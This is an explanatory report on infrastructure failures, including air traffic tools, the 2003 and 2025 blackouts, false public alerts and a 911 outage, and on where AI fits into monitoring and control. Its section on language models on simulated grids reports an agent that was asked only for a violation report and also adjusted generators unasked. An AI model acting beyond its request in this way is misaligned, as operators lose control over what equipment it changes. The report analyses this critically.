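For example, a planning tool might estimate that controllers in one region can handle 60 aircraft an hour when they can handle only 50. After three hours, 30 more aircraft would have departed than the region could accept, and controllers would have to slow them, reroute them or hold them in the air. If the tool estimated 40 instead, airlines would needlessly keep 30 flights on the ground over the same three hours. Controllers would keep aircraft apart in either case, and they could ask for a stop on departures if there were too many to manage.

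If a national tool misjudges a storm, the error could affect flights in every region that uses its forecast that afternoon, rather than only the flights that one person is planning.

Bad data could also cause the tool to make bad recommendations, even if its model were excellent. If it used live radar positions, a failed feed might look like empty sky, just as a report of zero usage made a busy Google service look idle. On an afternoon like 13 November, the tool could then recommend sending more aircraft into the regions where controllers could see the least. An ordinary program that compared the number of aircraft on radar with the number that had taken off could catch this before anyone acted on the recommendation.

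### Six outages in about a week

The ground stop was one of six prominent failures within about a week. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* collected the operators' explanations, most of which were brief.

| Organisation | When | Operator's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (email) | Shortly before the ground stop | A hidden defect overwhelmed servers under certain loads |
| FAA | Friday 13 November | A newly installed device overloaded the network |
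| JPMorgan Chase (banking) | Monday 16 November | An internal software bug |
| Apple | Tuesday 17 November | An internal update |
| National Security Agency (internal network) | Tuesday 17 November | Degraded service during scheduled maintenance |

Marriott International, the hotel company, also had a major outage that Tuesday. Officials and companies played down the idea that AI agents or a wider cyberattack had caused the failures. Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue University, objected that some of them had ruled out an attack while saying they did not know the cause.

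T.J. Marlin, chief executive of Guardrail Technologies, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suggested that the systems shared a supplier, an update or a dependency such as AI. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford University, thought a common cause very unlikely but did not rule it out. The timing supports Lin's view, because the six failures were spread over days, whereas CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 disabled its customers' computers within about an hour. The National Security Agency's network has no connection to the public internet, so the loss of a shared online service should not have disabled it. A defect in software that several of the organisations had installed could still have affected some of them at different times. Investigators could check this by comparing lists of suppliers and recent updates, but the public explanations are too vague for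 outsiders to do so.

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, suggested that AI contributed indirectly to the outages. He argued that AI now finds security weaknesses in so many systems so quickly that companies and agencies have to patch them all at once, and older systems cannot cope with that much change. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also attributed the outages to organisations patching and upgrading old systems, but did not emphasise AI as Warner did.

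Warner's mechanism is plausible. If an organisation makes twice as many changes, and hasty testing makes each one twice as likely to cause an outage, it can expect four times as many outages. But delaying updates is also dangerous. Google warned that week that attackers were using AI to study software updates, identify the weakness each one fixed, and exploit it.

The individual cases give Warner much less support. L3Harris was working at El Dorado because a telephone company was retiring a copper line, and its technician had first tried the installation in October. That was an upgrade, as Clayton said, but nobody has linked it to a security weakness. Microsoft described a defect that appeared under load and JPMorgan described a bug, but neither mentioned a patch. The National Security Agency's maintenance was scheduled, which does not sound like an emergency repair, although it may have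 included a patch. Apple's update fits best, but Apple did not say what it was for.

Coincidence is more likely than Marlin suggests, though how likely depends on how often outages of this size normally occur. If they occur independently at an average of two a week, the chance of six or more in a given week is about 1.7%, and the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 58%. At an average of one a week, the yearly chance falls to 3%. Marlin did not give the usual rate, so his claim is hard to assess. Publicity also makes clusters look larger. After a national ground stop, journalists were looking for other failures, and a maintenance problem on a classified network might have attracted little notice a month earlier.

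The best available count of network outages comes from CISA, the federal agency that coordinates infrastructure protection. On 18 November, CISA official Rob Karas said his team had compared outages in the previous week with the 52 weeks before it and found them "up a little bit" but not significantly (MeriTalk, 2026). This supports the explanation that is probably best for most of the cluster, which is coincidence combined with unusual publicity.

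Karas's comparison leaves some room for doubt. If "last week" meant the calendar week, it ended on 15 November and left out the failures at JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency. A simple count also gives a small company's outage the same weight as a national ground stop. And if AI had already been speeding up patching for most of the year, the 52 earlier weeks would include its effects, so a week that was normal compared with them could still have more outages than a week before AI sped up patching.

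## Power grids: the 2003 blackout and AI near physical controls

In November 2026 the FAA gained time by keeping aircraft at the gate. Grid operators have much less time to respond, because power plants must produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use at every moment. In August 2003, alarm software in Ohio stalled without warning, and a local problem grew into a blackout that affected about 50 million people. In April 2025, automatic protection disconnected one group of Spanish power plants after another until Spain and Portugal had no power. Neither investigation blamed AI, but suppliers now build it into the same kinds of equipment, including alarm systems and local controllers.

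### How the alarms stalled in Ohio

The utility FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. Its control room relied on software that collected readings from lines and plants and raised an alarm when something went wrong. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the alarm program stalled shortly after 14:14 while it was processing an event. New readings queued behind that event until they overflowed the available memory.

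The rest of the system still collected correct data and sent it to neighbouring companies. FirstEnergy's operators could have found the same data by checking screen by screen, but they did not know they needed to, because the system had no way to alert them that its alarms had failed.

When the main server failed at 14:41, its programs moved automatically to the backup server. The alarm program moved in its stalled state, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08, saw that every program was running and concluded that they had fixed the problem. The alarm program was running but still frozen, and the technicians did not ask the control room whether alarms had returned.

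FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, called about a line that had briefly shut off. When AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its own equipment, the operator replied that he had no alarms and so saw no problem.

A long gap between alarms can be evidence of a fault. If a control room averages one alarm every five minutes, and alarms arrive independently, the chance of 30 minutes without one is e⁻⁶, or about 1 in 400. A program could check for such gaps.

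A second monitoring system was also not working properly that afternoon. The Midwest ISO, which coordinated the region's grid, had software that estimated the state of the network and tested what would happen if another line failed. At 12:15 the software stopped producing usable results because it had the wrong status for one line. To fix the problem, an analyst turned off the setting that ran the software every five minutes, then forgot to turn it back on and went to lunch. Later the software had the wrong status for a different line, and an operator mistakenly confirmed that this line was in service. Full automatic operation returned at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

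### An hour of line failures, then seven minutes

FirstEnergy's Harding-Chamberlin line was carrying 44% of its rated load when it touched a tree and shut off at 15:05. The Hanna-Juniper line also touched a tree and shut off at 15:32, as did the Star-South Canton line at 15:41. None of the three was overloaded, but FirstEnergy had let the trees grow too tall.

When a line shuts off, its power immediately shifts to the remaining lines. If three equal lines each carry 60% of their capacity, losing one raises the other two to 90%, and losing a second leaves the last at 180%. In Ohio, the extra load fell on smaller lines, and sixteen of them failed, starting at 15:39.

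At 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm, a FirstEnergy operator told the technicians that the company had "something seriously sick". They discussed a full restart of the computer system but decided against it, partly because the operators would have had even less information during the restart.

The task force concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the wider blackout, which interrupted 61,800 MW. If each megawatt lost does the same harm, the cut is worth making whenever the chance of a blackout exceeds 1,500/61,800, or about 2.4%. Operators who knew that three major lines were down would have had good reason to make the cut. But they might have struggled to do so in time, because FirstEnergy could disconnect few of its customers remotely.

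The last chance to prevent the blackout passed at 16:05:57, when a relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line, although the line had not touched anything. The relay was designed to detect short circuits by measuring the ratio of voltage to current, which falls in a short circuit because voltage drops and current rises. Heavy load also lowered the ratio here. With voltage at about 91% of normal and current at 120% of the line's rating, the ratio was 0.91/1.2, or 76% of its value at full voltage and rated current. The relay worked as designed, but it produced a false positive by treating the overload as a distant short circuit.

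More relays then misread overloads in the same way. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down, and the blackout covered parts of eight states and Ontario. Some places in the United States had no power for four days. Estimates of the American cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

FirstEnergy's alarm program stopped warning operators, which left them unaware of the problem for most of the only hour in which they could have acted. The program did this harm without sending a wrong command to any line, so a monitoring system that stops giving warnings can be as dangerous as a control system that makes a mistake.

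Sending the alarm program an artificial fault every minute, and having a separate computer warn staff if no alarm appeared, would have caught the stall. The same test might miss an AI detector that has become less accurate, because the detector might still recognise an easy test case. Staff would also need to replay real past faults, including subtle ones.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

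In the blackout of 28 April 2025, operators in Spain had less than half a minute after the first major disconnection, compared with the hour the Ohio operators had in 2003. The blackout affected about 60 million people, according to *Versorgungsunterbrechung und Netzwiederaufbau auf der iberischen Halbinsel am 28. und 29. April* (2025), an early analysis by the German university FAU. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe in Europe in over 20 years in its summary, *28 April 2025 Blackout*.

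The problem was excessive voltage. Alternating current involves reactive power, energy that moves back and forth to maintain the electric and magnetic fields around lines and machines. Lightly loaded lines produce a surplus of reactive power, which raises the voltage. Power plants can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, but they stop absorbing it when they disconnect.

According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), plants in Granada producing 355 MW disconnected at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW in Badajoz followed at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across five provinces a second later. The voltage kept rising, which triggered protection systems at more plants. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had shut off. The remaining direct-current links to France shut off at 12:33:23, and the system collapsed 26 seconds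 after the Granada disconnection, as Enlit World reported.

Those three groups of plants produced a total of 2,010 MW. Digital Substation puts unserved demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, together almost 16 times as much. It reports that restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 hours in Portugal.

Automatic load-shedding, which disconnects customers to protect the rest of the grid, operated in both countries but could not stop the collapse. It helps when a grid has too little generation or overloaded lines. Spain's lines were already too lightly loaded, and disconnecting customers tends to unload them further. Load-shedding was therefore of little use in Spain, though it might have saved the grid in Ohio. An AI controller that had learned from earlier blackouts to shed load could have mistakenly done the same in Spain.

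Spain had shunt reactors that would have helped. These large coils absorb reactive power, and staff had connected about 58% of their capacity by 12:32. Staff had disconnected some of the reactors shortly before, when voltages were low, and there was no time to reconnect them manually.

Protection settings were also a problem. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to run as high as 435 kilovolts, while Portugal's limit was 420. Yet the Spanish grid was at only 417.9 kilovolts when protection on the lower-voltage side of the Granada transformer acted, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid. Power Magazine reported that some plants appeared to have kept the manufacturer's default settings for voltage support.

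Disconnecting protects a plant's own equipment. But if many plants disconnect at similar voltages, each disconnection makes the next more likely, and R in the cascade formula rises above 1. AI controllers could create the same danger if many plants used the same model and it reacted to high voltage the same way at each one.

The blackout led to arguments over Spain's reliance on wind and solar power. ENTSO-E's panel found no single cause. It found that many renewable plants kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they could not respond to voltage, and that some conventional plants had not given the support the rules required. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, denied any wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. A Red Eléctrica employee sat on the panel, though experts from two unaffected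 operators led it.

There would have been time for human approval in Ohio, but not in Spain once the cascade had started. This is a fair argument for more automation, but a weaker one for AI. ENTSO-E says the solutions are already available, and a conventional controller can switch on a shunt reactor when voltage passes a set limit.

### Where AI sits in a control system

In December 2025, CISA and security agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The advice sorts uses of AI by the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing an industrial network into levels.

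| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors and valves | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Spotting odd readings, balancing load, holding a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems for one process | Warning operators of early equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervisory systems for a whole site | Predicting maintenance, recommending actions |
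| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Analysing exported data, improving workflows, detecting threats |

Levels 0 to 3 typically use smaller models that predict or classify, while large language models and AI agents are mostly on the business networks. The list mixes established uses with potential ones, so it doesn't show how many grid operators have adopted each. Its named contributors are an oil company and five technology suppliers, with no grid operators among them. Unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations also contributed.

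Power-sector suppliers have begun to equip their devices with a model that predicts how grid frequency will change. A utility could therefore acquire AI without deciding to adopt it, just by replacing an old controller. CISA advises operators to use contracts to require suppliers to disclose AI features and let the operator turn them off.

AI that changes control settings poses more risk than AI that only advises. If a model recommends replacing a transformer, an engineer makes the decision and can put it through the usual review, but a model that adjusts a controller directly can cause trouble before anyone notices. The agencies want operators to limit such control unless a person can intervene, and they write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

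An AI system that only advises staff is safer than one that controls equipment only if staff can manage without the advice. FirstEnergy's alarm program was advisory, and its failure still contributed to one of the largest blackouts in North American history. Before classifying an AI monitor as low-risk, a grid operator should establish what staff would do if it stopped sending alerts.

### Drift, false alarms and dependence

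A model drifts when conditions move away from those in its training data. For instance, a model trained on a town's electricity demand before most homes had solar panels might forecast demand incorrectly on a sunny afternoon. Drift can happen without any change to the model, so an operator who reviews only software changes will miss it.

False alarms distract operators and can cause unnecessary shutdowns. When real faults are rare, most of a model's warnings may be false, as with intrusion alarms. If staff start to ignore the warnings, the model becomes nearly as useless as one that has stalled. The agencies advise operators to compare false positives with the true rate of faults before relying on a system.

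Dependence on AI is harder to measure. Staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand, or may trust the AI over other evidence. FirstEnergy's operators made a similar mistake without AI when they trusted their silent alarm system over repeated phone calls. The agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as voltage readings, separate sensors and what they can see or hear.

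The agencies propose that operators record a known good state, meaning settings and behaviour they know to be safe, so that they can tell when to restore the system from a backup. The agencies also propose that operators set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people, but let each operator choose the numbers.

A fallback also has to be fast enough. Returning control to people would have worked in Ohio but not in Spain, where manual switching was already too slow. Wherever AI controls voltage, conventional automatic control has to stay installed and ready to take over within seconds. The cost of keeping it offsets some of the savings that might have justified the AI.

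The remedy that depends least on how the model behaves is to send data out of the operational technology (OT) network to a separate AI system that has no standing access back in. If that system has no route to a breaker, it can't open one, however badly it fails. This separation also protects against an intruder who tries to reach the plant by taking over the AI system. The system can still give advice, but it can't control equipment directly.

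The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) advises operators to add AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies that issued it acknowledge that current AI standards were written mostly for office computing rather than industrial equipment. By contrast, after the 2003 blackout, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force called for compliance with grid reliability rules in general to be mandatory, with substantial penalties for violations.

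### Language models on simulated grids

Researchers have started to test language models on the kind of direct control the agencies want to limit, though only in simulation. *Grid-Agent* (2025) combines language-model agents with numerical solvers, conventional programs that calculate voltages and power flows. The agents look for breaches of the network's limits and plan corrections. The paper presents the system as an exploration.

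*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes a similar system called GridDebugAgent, which can change generators' output, cut customers' load, switch lines and adjust voltage. After each change, it runs a power-flow calculation to check that voltages are within 5% of their nominal value and that no line carries more than its rating. Each test network goes through 13 scenarios: four in which the calculation at first has no solution, three with voltage problems, three with overloaded lines, two with lost equipment, and one with the normal network.

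In a worked example, a user told the agent to disconnect a line and report any violations. The voltage rose to 7% above nominal at one point and 9% at another. The agent took two rounds of lowering the generators' settings and repeating the calculation to reach a result with no remaining violations.

The user asked only for a report, but the agent also changed the generators. Its designers presumably wanted it to make repairs, and in a simulation this does no harm. In a live control room, the agent would have gone from giving advice to controlling equipment without anyone asking it to.

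The example shows that such a repair is possible, but it does not show how often the agent would succeed. Thirteen scenarios are too few to establish reliability. Even if an agent solved all 13 and they were a random sample of the problems it would face, its true failure rate could be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level.

GridDebugAgent would flag some voltages that Spanish rules allowed, because Spain's limit of 435 kilovolts is 8.75% above nominal. When the Granada transformer disconnected, 26 seconds before the Iberian collapse, the main grid was at 417.9 kilovolts, 4.5% above nominal. An agent that checked only the 400-kilovolt grid would have found nothing wrong at that moment. A standard power-flow calculation also shows where voltages settle after a change, so it would miss a cascade that develops before they settle.

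Checking each proposed repair with a conventional solver is still a sensible design, because the solver applies the laws of physics however persuasive the language model's reasoning is. But the check is reliable only if the grid data are accurate. In 2003, the Midwest ISO's software repeatedly had the wrong status for a line, and an agent working from the same data could have approved a harmful repair. Researchers could test for this by replaying the afternoon of 14 August 2003 with the wrong line data left in and counting how many of the agent's commands would have made the real grid worse.

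## Public warnings: three false alerts

In Ohio in 2003, alarm software caused damage by failing to issue alarms. Public warning systems can fail in the same way, but they can also send false alerts to millions of people. In December 2025, an automatic system warned of an earthquake in Nevada that did not happen. In January 2025, a software fault sent an evacuation warning for one fire to nearly 10 million people in Los Angeles County, and in January 2018, an official in Hawaii mistakenly announced an incoming missile. The official accounts do not list AI as a cause of any of these alerts, although AI already helps detect hazards and translate warnings.

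### How a warning reaches a phone

FEMA counts more than 1,800 authorities that can send alerts through its Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS). An official writes the message and marks the target area in commercial software, which sends both to the IPAWS gateway in a standard format. The gateway checks the sender's identity and the format. It then forwards the message to phone companies, radio and television stations, weather radio and internet services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026).

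FEMA does not check whether an alert is true. The Homeland Security Department's inspector general (DHS OIG) explained in *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018) that FEMA staff cannot see local emergencies, so they would not notice if a county sent a thunderstorm warning when it meant to send a flood warning. Phone companies and broadcasters do not check either. McGinnis (2018), speaking for their regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told senators in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that these companies have no discretion under the system to question an alert. A false alert from an authorised sender therefore reaches phones as quickly as a true one.

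Most phone companies send alerts by cell broadcast, in which a tower transmits one message to every phone in range. If the sender cancels an alert, the network stops repeating it, but the message stays on the phones that already received it. To tell people that the danger was false, the sender has to write and send a second alert.

Wireless carriers repeat alerts on different schedules. In 2021, AT&T repeated them every 60 seconds, while Verizon repeated them once, a minute after the first transmission, according to the FCC's *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026). Cancelling an alert after five minutes mainly helps people who have just arrived in the area or switched on their phones.

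Companies must cover the whole target area and overshoot it by no more than a tenth of a mile. The limit does not apply to older phones and networks or to phones with location services turned off. In June 2026, the FCC proposed ending exceptions that it considers outdated. The FCC has also waived the limit for earthquake warnings.

### The Nevada earthquake that did not happen

The US Geological Survey's (USGS) ShakeAlert system detects the first waves of an earthquake and tries to warn people before the stronger ones arrive. At 8:07 a.m. on 4 December 2025, it issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake east of Carson City, Nevada. The automatic summary (ShakeAlert, 2025) listed warning times before strong shaking of about 7 seconds for Carson City, 12 for Reno and 15 for South Lake Tahoe. No person could have reviewed the readings and approved a warning in that time. Staff on watch checked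 the data only after the alert had gone out, according to Fox 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*.

The software had misread signals from five seismometers. USGS's preliminary analysis, *Updates ShakeAlert false alert M5.9 earthquake near Carson City, NV* (2026), traced three of the false readings to faulty communications between Reno and the agency's data centres. The fourth seismometer had malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a city, had picked up local noise, which is common but rarely strong enough to matter. ShakeAlert's safeguards against such signals "proved insufficient".

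ShakeAlert needs at least four sensors to trigger an alert, Fox 5 DC reported. That rule gives good protection only if the sensors fail independently. If each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false reading at a given moment, the probability that four particular sensors are all wrong together is 0.001⁴, or 1 in a trillion. But if three of them share a communications link that has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting all their signals, a link fault and a false reading from the fourth sensor are enough, and the probability rises to 1 in a million.

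Software could count all the sensors on one link as a single source, but a remote area with only one link might then get no warning of a real earthquake. The USGS has not said whether it is considering this change.

The false warning went out as a wireless emergency alert, through the MyShake app and through phones' operating systems. People in the San Francisco Bay Area, more than 200 miles away, received messages telling them to drop, cover and hold on. At least one television station reported the earthquake, according to KQED. The USGS had deleted the earthquake from its website by 8:20, according to KFI AM 640's *USGS Shares False Report On 5.9-Magnitude Earthquake In US* (2025). It posted an apology at 8:45, according to SFist's *That 5.9M earthquake warning out of Nevada appears to have been fake* (2025).

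An earlier correction seems possible. ShakeAlert's 8:12 summary still had no confirmed location from the national seismic network. A location still missing after five minutes could prompt someone to check nearby stations and release a correction written in advance. It doesn't prove that the alert was false, since a strong earthquake can knock out instruments.

In January 2026 the USGS was still working on how the software recognises false triggers. In March, a technical glitch led to more false earthquake reports in Northern California, but no loud phone alerts, according to SFist's *Another technical glitch caused false earthquake alerts to go out* (2026). The March glitch may have had a different cause from the earlier false alert, so it does not show that the agency's repairs failed.

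The AI Incident Database lists the December alert as *Incident 1303*. But the USGS account describes faulty signals and inadequate software checks and does not mention AI, so the case is better classed as a failure of ordinary automation.

### How Los Angeles County lost its target area

Los Angeles County sends alerts with software from Genasys. The software divides the county into fixed zones, so commanders at a fire can name the zones in danger and staff at the emergency operations centre can select them on a screen. Staff used to draw each area by hand and move files between systems, which Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress was slow and prone to errors.

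At 3:56 p.m. on 9 January 2025, staff sent an evacuation warning for the Kenneth Fire. They had correctly selected zones in and around Calabasas, Agoura Hills and West Hills, but the outline of those zones never reached the IPAWS channel for wireless alerts. Genasys, the software vendor, believes a network disruption caused this. The software sent the message anyway, without notifying staff that the outline was missing or that the warning would go to the whole county, according to Rep. Robert Garcia's office in *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* (2025).

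Nearly 10 million residents and some people in neighbouring counties received the warning. It gave the location only as "in your area" (Campus Safety, *False Los Angeles Wildfire Evacuation Warnings Spark Panic*, 2025), so people in Long Beach or San Pedro could not tell that the fire was miles away.

When an alert had no outlined area, the software had sent it to the whole county. Blocking every alert without an outline would also be risky, because people near the fire might get no warning. Genasys has since added a notice that appears when an alert is about to go county-wide, which leaves the decision to a staff member who knows where the fire is.

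That prompt is more reassuring than the repair of the underlying fault. Genasys traced the error to a new version of its user interface but could not reproduce it, so nobody can be sure the fault is gone. Ordinary code could add another check by holding a message for confirmation when it would reach far more people than live in the zones staff selected, such as 10 million people instead of 50,000.

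The county cancelled the alert after 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction 20 minutes later. If AT&T still repeated alerts every 60 seconds, it transmitted the warning three times before the cancellation.

Some phones kept receiving old warnings for days. The county at first repeated federal officials' explanation that cell equipment was sending stored messages as its power returned. Garcia's investigation later attributed the repeats to overloaded networks, long alert durations and the lack of unique message identifiers. The FCC has since proposed a universal identification number so that equipment can recognise and block duplicates.

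The county let the state send its wireless alerts until 30 January, then went back to Genasys. Replacing the staff with an AI agent would not have prevented the error, because the staff chose the right zones and the outline disappeared afterwards.

### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, a supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency ran an unannounced missile drill during a shift change. He played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also contained the sentence "this is not a drill". The incoming supervisor was not in the room and had misunderstood who was taking part. One officer later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", and believed the threat was real.

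The Hawaii officer chose the live missile alert from a menu that also listed test messages. The software then displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) reports that the same prompt appeared before tests and that the software did not show the alert's text again. An officer who believed a missile was coming would naturally click yes. The later prompt in Los Angeles is more useful because it gives staff a fact they may not know.

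| Local time | Event | Minutes after the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert | 0 |
| 8:08 | His own phone sounds, and the room learns that the alert is live | 1 |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert | 5 |
| 8:20 | It posts a denial on Facebook and Twitter | 13 |
| 8:30 | It reaches FEMA for advice on its second attempt | 23 |
| 8:31 | An official begins writing the correction | 24 |
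| 8:45 | The correction goes to phones, radio and television | 38 |

The agency knew of the mistake almost at once, but it had no procedure for a false alert and no correction ready to send. Staff wanted FEMA's advice on the right type of message, though they did not need its permission to send one. The call to FEMA took less than a minute once someone answered. If the agency had sent a prepared correction when it cancelled the alert, people would have waited 5 minutes for it instead of 38. Hawaii has since written a correction to keep ready for future false alerts.

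It also now requires two officers to approve every alert and test. McGinnis testified that a second approval would have prevented the error, since everyone else in the room knew it was a drill. In Los Angeles, a second person would probably have approved the warning too, because the screen showed nothing wrong. For an earthquake alert, there is no time to get a second approval.

The inspector general found that FEMA did not require alert software to let users preview or cancel a message. Monterey Park, California, had sent a live alert when it meant to send a test, and its software had no way to cancel the alert. FEMA agreed to add such requirements to its agreements with alerting authorities. According to Garcia's office, by May 2025 FEMA had still not fully set up certification for users and software suppliers, five years after Congress required improvements.

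### Warnings that never came

Officials who fear a false alarm may send a warning too late or not at all. ProPublica reported that officials in Kerr County, Texas, sent no IPAWS alerts during the floods of 4 July 2025, as the Guadalupe River rose past homes and summer camps. The National Weather Service had issued its own flood warnings, but residents got no local instructions through the same channel. Steven Kuhr, a former emergency management director for New York state, told ProPublica that colleagues had lost their jobs after warning of disasters that did not materialize.

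This reluctance is older than phone alerts. State and local officials in Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama did not use the broadcast alert system before Hurricane Katrina made landfall in 2005, though some gave warnings in other ways.

In the same week in Los Angeles County, the Kenneth Fire warning reached millions of people who did not need it, and people threatened by the Eaton Fire received alerts that reviewers called "outdated, unclear and contradictory", according to LAist's *After-Action Report Finds 'Outdated, Unclear and Contradictory' Alerts Hampered Eaton Fire Evacuations* (2025). OPB's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025) reported that older residents who did not follow alerts on their phones faced a greater risk of leaving late. The January fires killed 31 people, but that total doesn't show how many would have survived with better warnings.

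### When a doubtful alarm is worth sending

If missing a real earthquake does 50 times as much harm as a false alert, issuing a warning is the better choice whenever the probability of an earthquake is above 1/51, or about 2%. Of every 51 alerts issued at exactly that probability, 50 would be false, and the one real warning would prevent as much harm as the 50 false ones cause. An agency that aims for very few false alerts is therefore likely to miss too many emergencies.

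But a warning rarely prevents all the harm. If seven seconds of notice prevents only a tenth of it, the preventable harm from a missed earthquake is 5 times the harm from a false alert, and the rule's threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17%.

The rule also applies to each area separately. With the same ratio of 50 to 1, Los Angeles County could reasonably have warned every zone with more than a 2% chance of needing to evacuate. Those zones might have covered a larger area than staff selected, but they would not have included San Pedro.

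A low threshold does not stop a false alert when the software assigns high confidence to a false detection. Readings from five sensors appeared to confirm the Nevada earthquake, so the alert might have passed even a 50% threshold. The USGS has to correct how the software evaluates evidence, since a higher threshold would mainly delay or block warnings of real earthquakes.

### Do false alerts make people ignore real ones?

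After the false alert in Hawaii, an FCC official said it had damaged the credibility of alerts. That is plausible, but the official gave no measurement. Tornado warnings, which are frequent enough to study, provide better evidence, but it is mixed.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes in places with different false-alarm rates. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

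*Cry Wolf Effect?*, a 2019 study by JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto, found no such effect in surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether residents said they took shelter, and residents' estimates of the rate were inaccurate. Simmons and Sutter's result deserves somewhat more weight because they counted deaths and injuries, while survey answers may not match what people do. Neither study shows how people respond after a single dramatic error like Hawaii's.

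The rule can account for lost trust. Suppose a false earthquake alert makes 2% of people ignore the next real one. If a missed earthquake does 50 times as much harm as a false alert, the lost trust adds 2% of 50, or 1, to the harm of the false alert. That doubles the harm and raises the threshold from 2% to 3.8%. If 20% of people ignored the next warning, the threshold would be 18%. Agencies therefore need to know how large the effect is.

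Some people may turn off every alert except national ones, which the system doesn't let them disable. Correct warnings can also annoy people. ABC7 News' *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* reports that when a real magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck Mendocino County, California, ShakeAlert notified well over a million people, many of whom felt nothing. To them, the alert may have seemed like another false alarm.

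### Where AI fits

AI is best established in detection. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built MyShake with a neural network that distinguishes earthquake shaking from ordinary phone movement. California's fire agency uses AI to look for smoke in images from more than 1,000 cameras, and its staff check the images before sending crews, because a fire usually allows a minute or two for review. An AI earthquake detector would have to issue alerts without human review, as ShakeAlert did. It might learn to recognise a corrupted signal, but it could also fail on a kind of corruption missing from its training data.

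Genasys uses an algorithm to draw alert areas, according to CBS News' *Company behind incorrect evacuation alert in Los Angeles*, but has not described it as AI. A model that predicts how a fire will spread could suggest zones to warn. Its errors would be hard to judge from public reaction, because people who receive a needless warning complain at once, while people in a zone the model left out may not know they were in danger.

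There seems to be no public account of an AI agent writing and sending a live alert through IPAWS. Using a model to help draft alerts is reasonable, since it could point out that "in your area" doesn't name a place. Giving an agent the credentials to send alerts is much riskier, because the gateway would accept a false alert from it just as it accepted Hawaii's. FEMA runs a closed test lab where officials can practise sending alerts without reaching the public. An agency could test an agent there by playing it the contradictory Hawaii recording many times, with small changes, and counting how often it chose the live alert.

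In 2023 the Weather Service began translating forecasts and warnings with AI software from the company LILT. The translations stopped for several weeks in 2025 when the contract lapsed. Fluent speakers need to check such translations, because an official who cannot read the language would not notice if "be ready to evacuate" had become "evacuate now". A small county may have nobody on duty at night who can do this, but for common emergencies it could use templates that fluent speakers have translated and checked in advance. The FCC adopted this approach for phone alerts in 2023.

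## Emergency calls and disaster response: 911 centres, FEMA and the Weather Service

In April 2014 a software counter reached its limit and cut off 911 calls to 81 centres in seven states. Investigators blamed a coding error in ordinary software, not AI. AI now helps some dispatchers assess calls, and FEMA uses it to look for damaged buildings. A National Weather Service office has also used it to draw a map, which showed towns that do not exist.

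### The counter that stopped 911 calls

Telephone companies used to route 911 calls through switches fairly close to the caller. By 2014, calls in Washington State went to a routing hub in Englewood, Colorado, or Miami, Florida, and then back to a local centre. Intrado, which ran both hubs, provided some part of the 911 service for about half the country's centres.

Many centres still received their calls over an older type of telephone line. The software at Englewood assigned a line to each of those calls and logged the assignment under the next number in a sequence. The FCC's *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014) explains that Intrado had programmed a maximum for these numbers. IEEE Spectrum, quoting the Washington Post, put the maximum at 40 million. The sequence reached its maximum at 11:54 p.m. Pacific time on 9 April. The software then stopped assigning lines, and new calls waited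 until they timed out.

A test has to run for a very long time to reveal such a fault. If the hub assigned numbers to 50,000 calls a day, a test with a full day's traffic would use about 0.1% of the limit and reveal no problem. An engineer who read the code or looked up the counter's value could have predicted the failure to within a few days.

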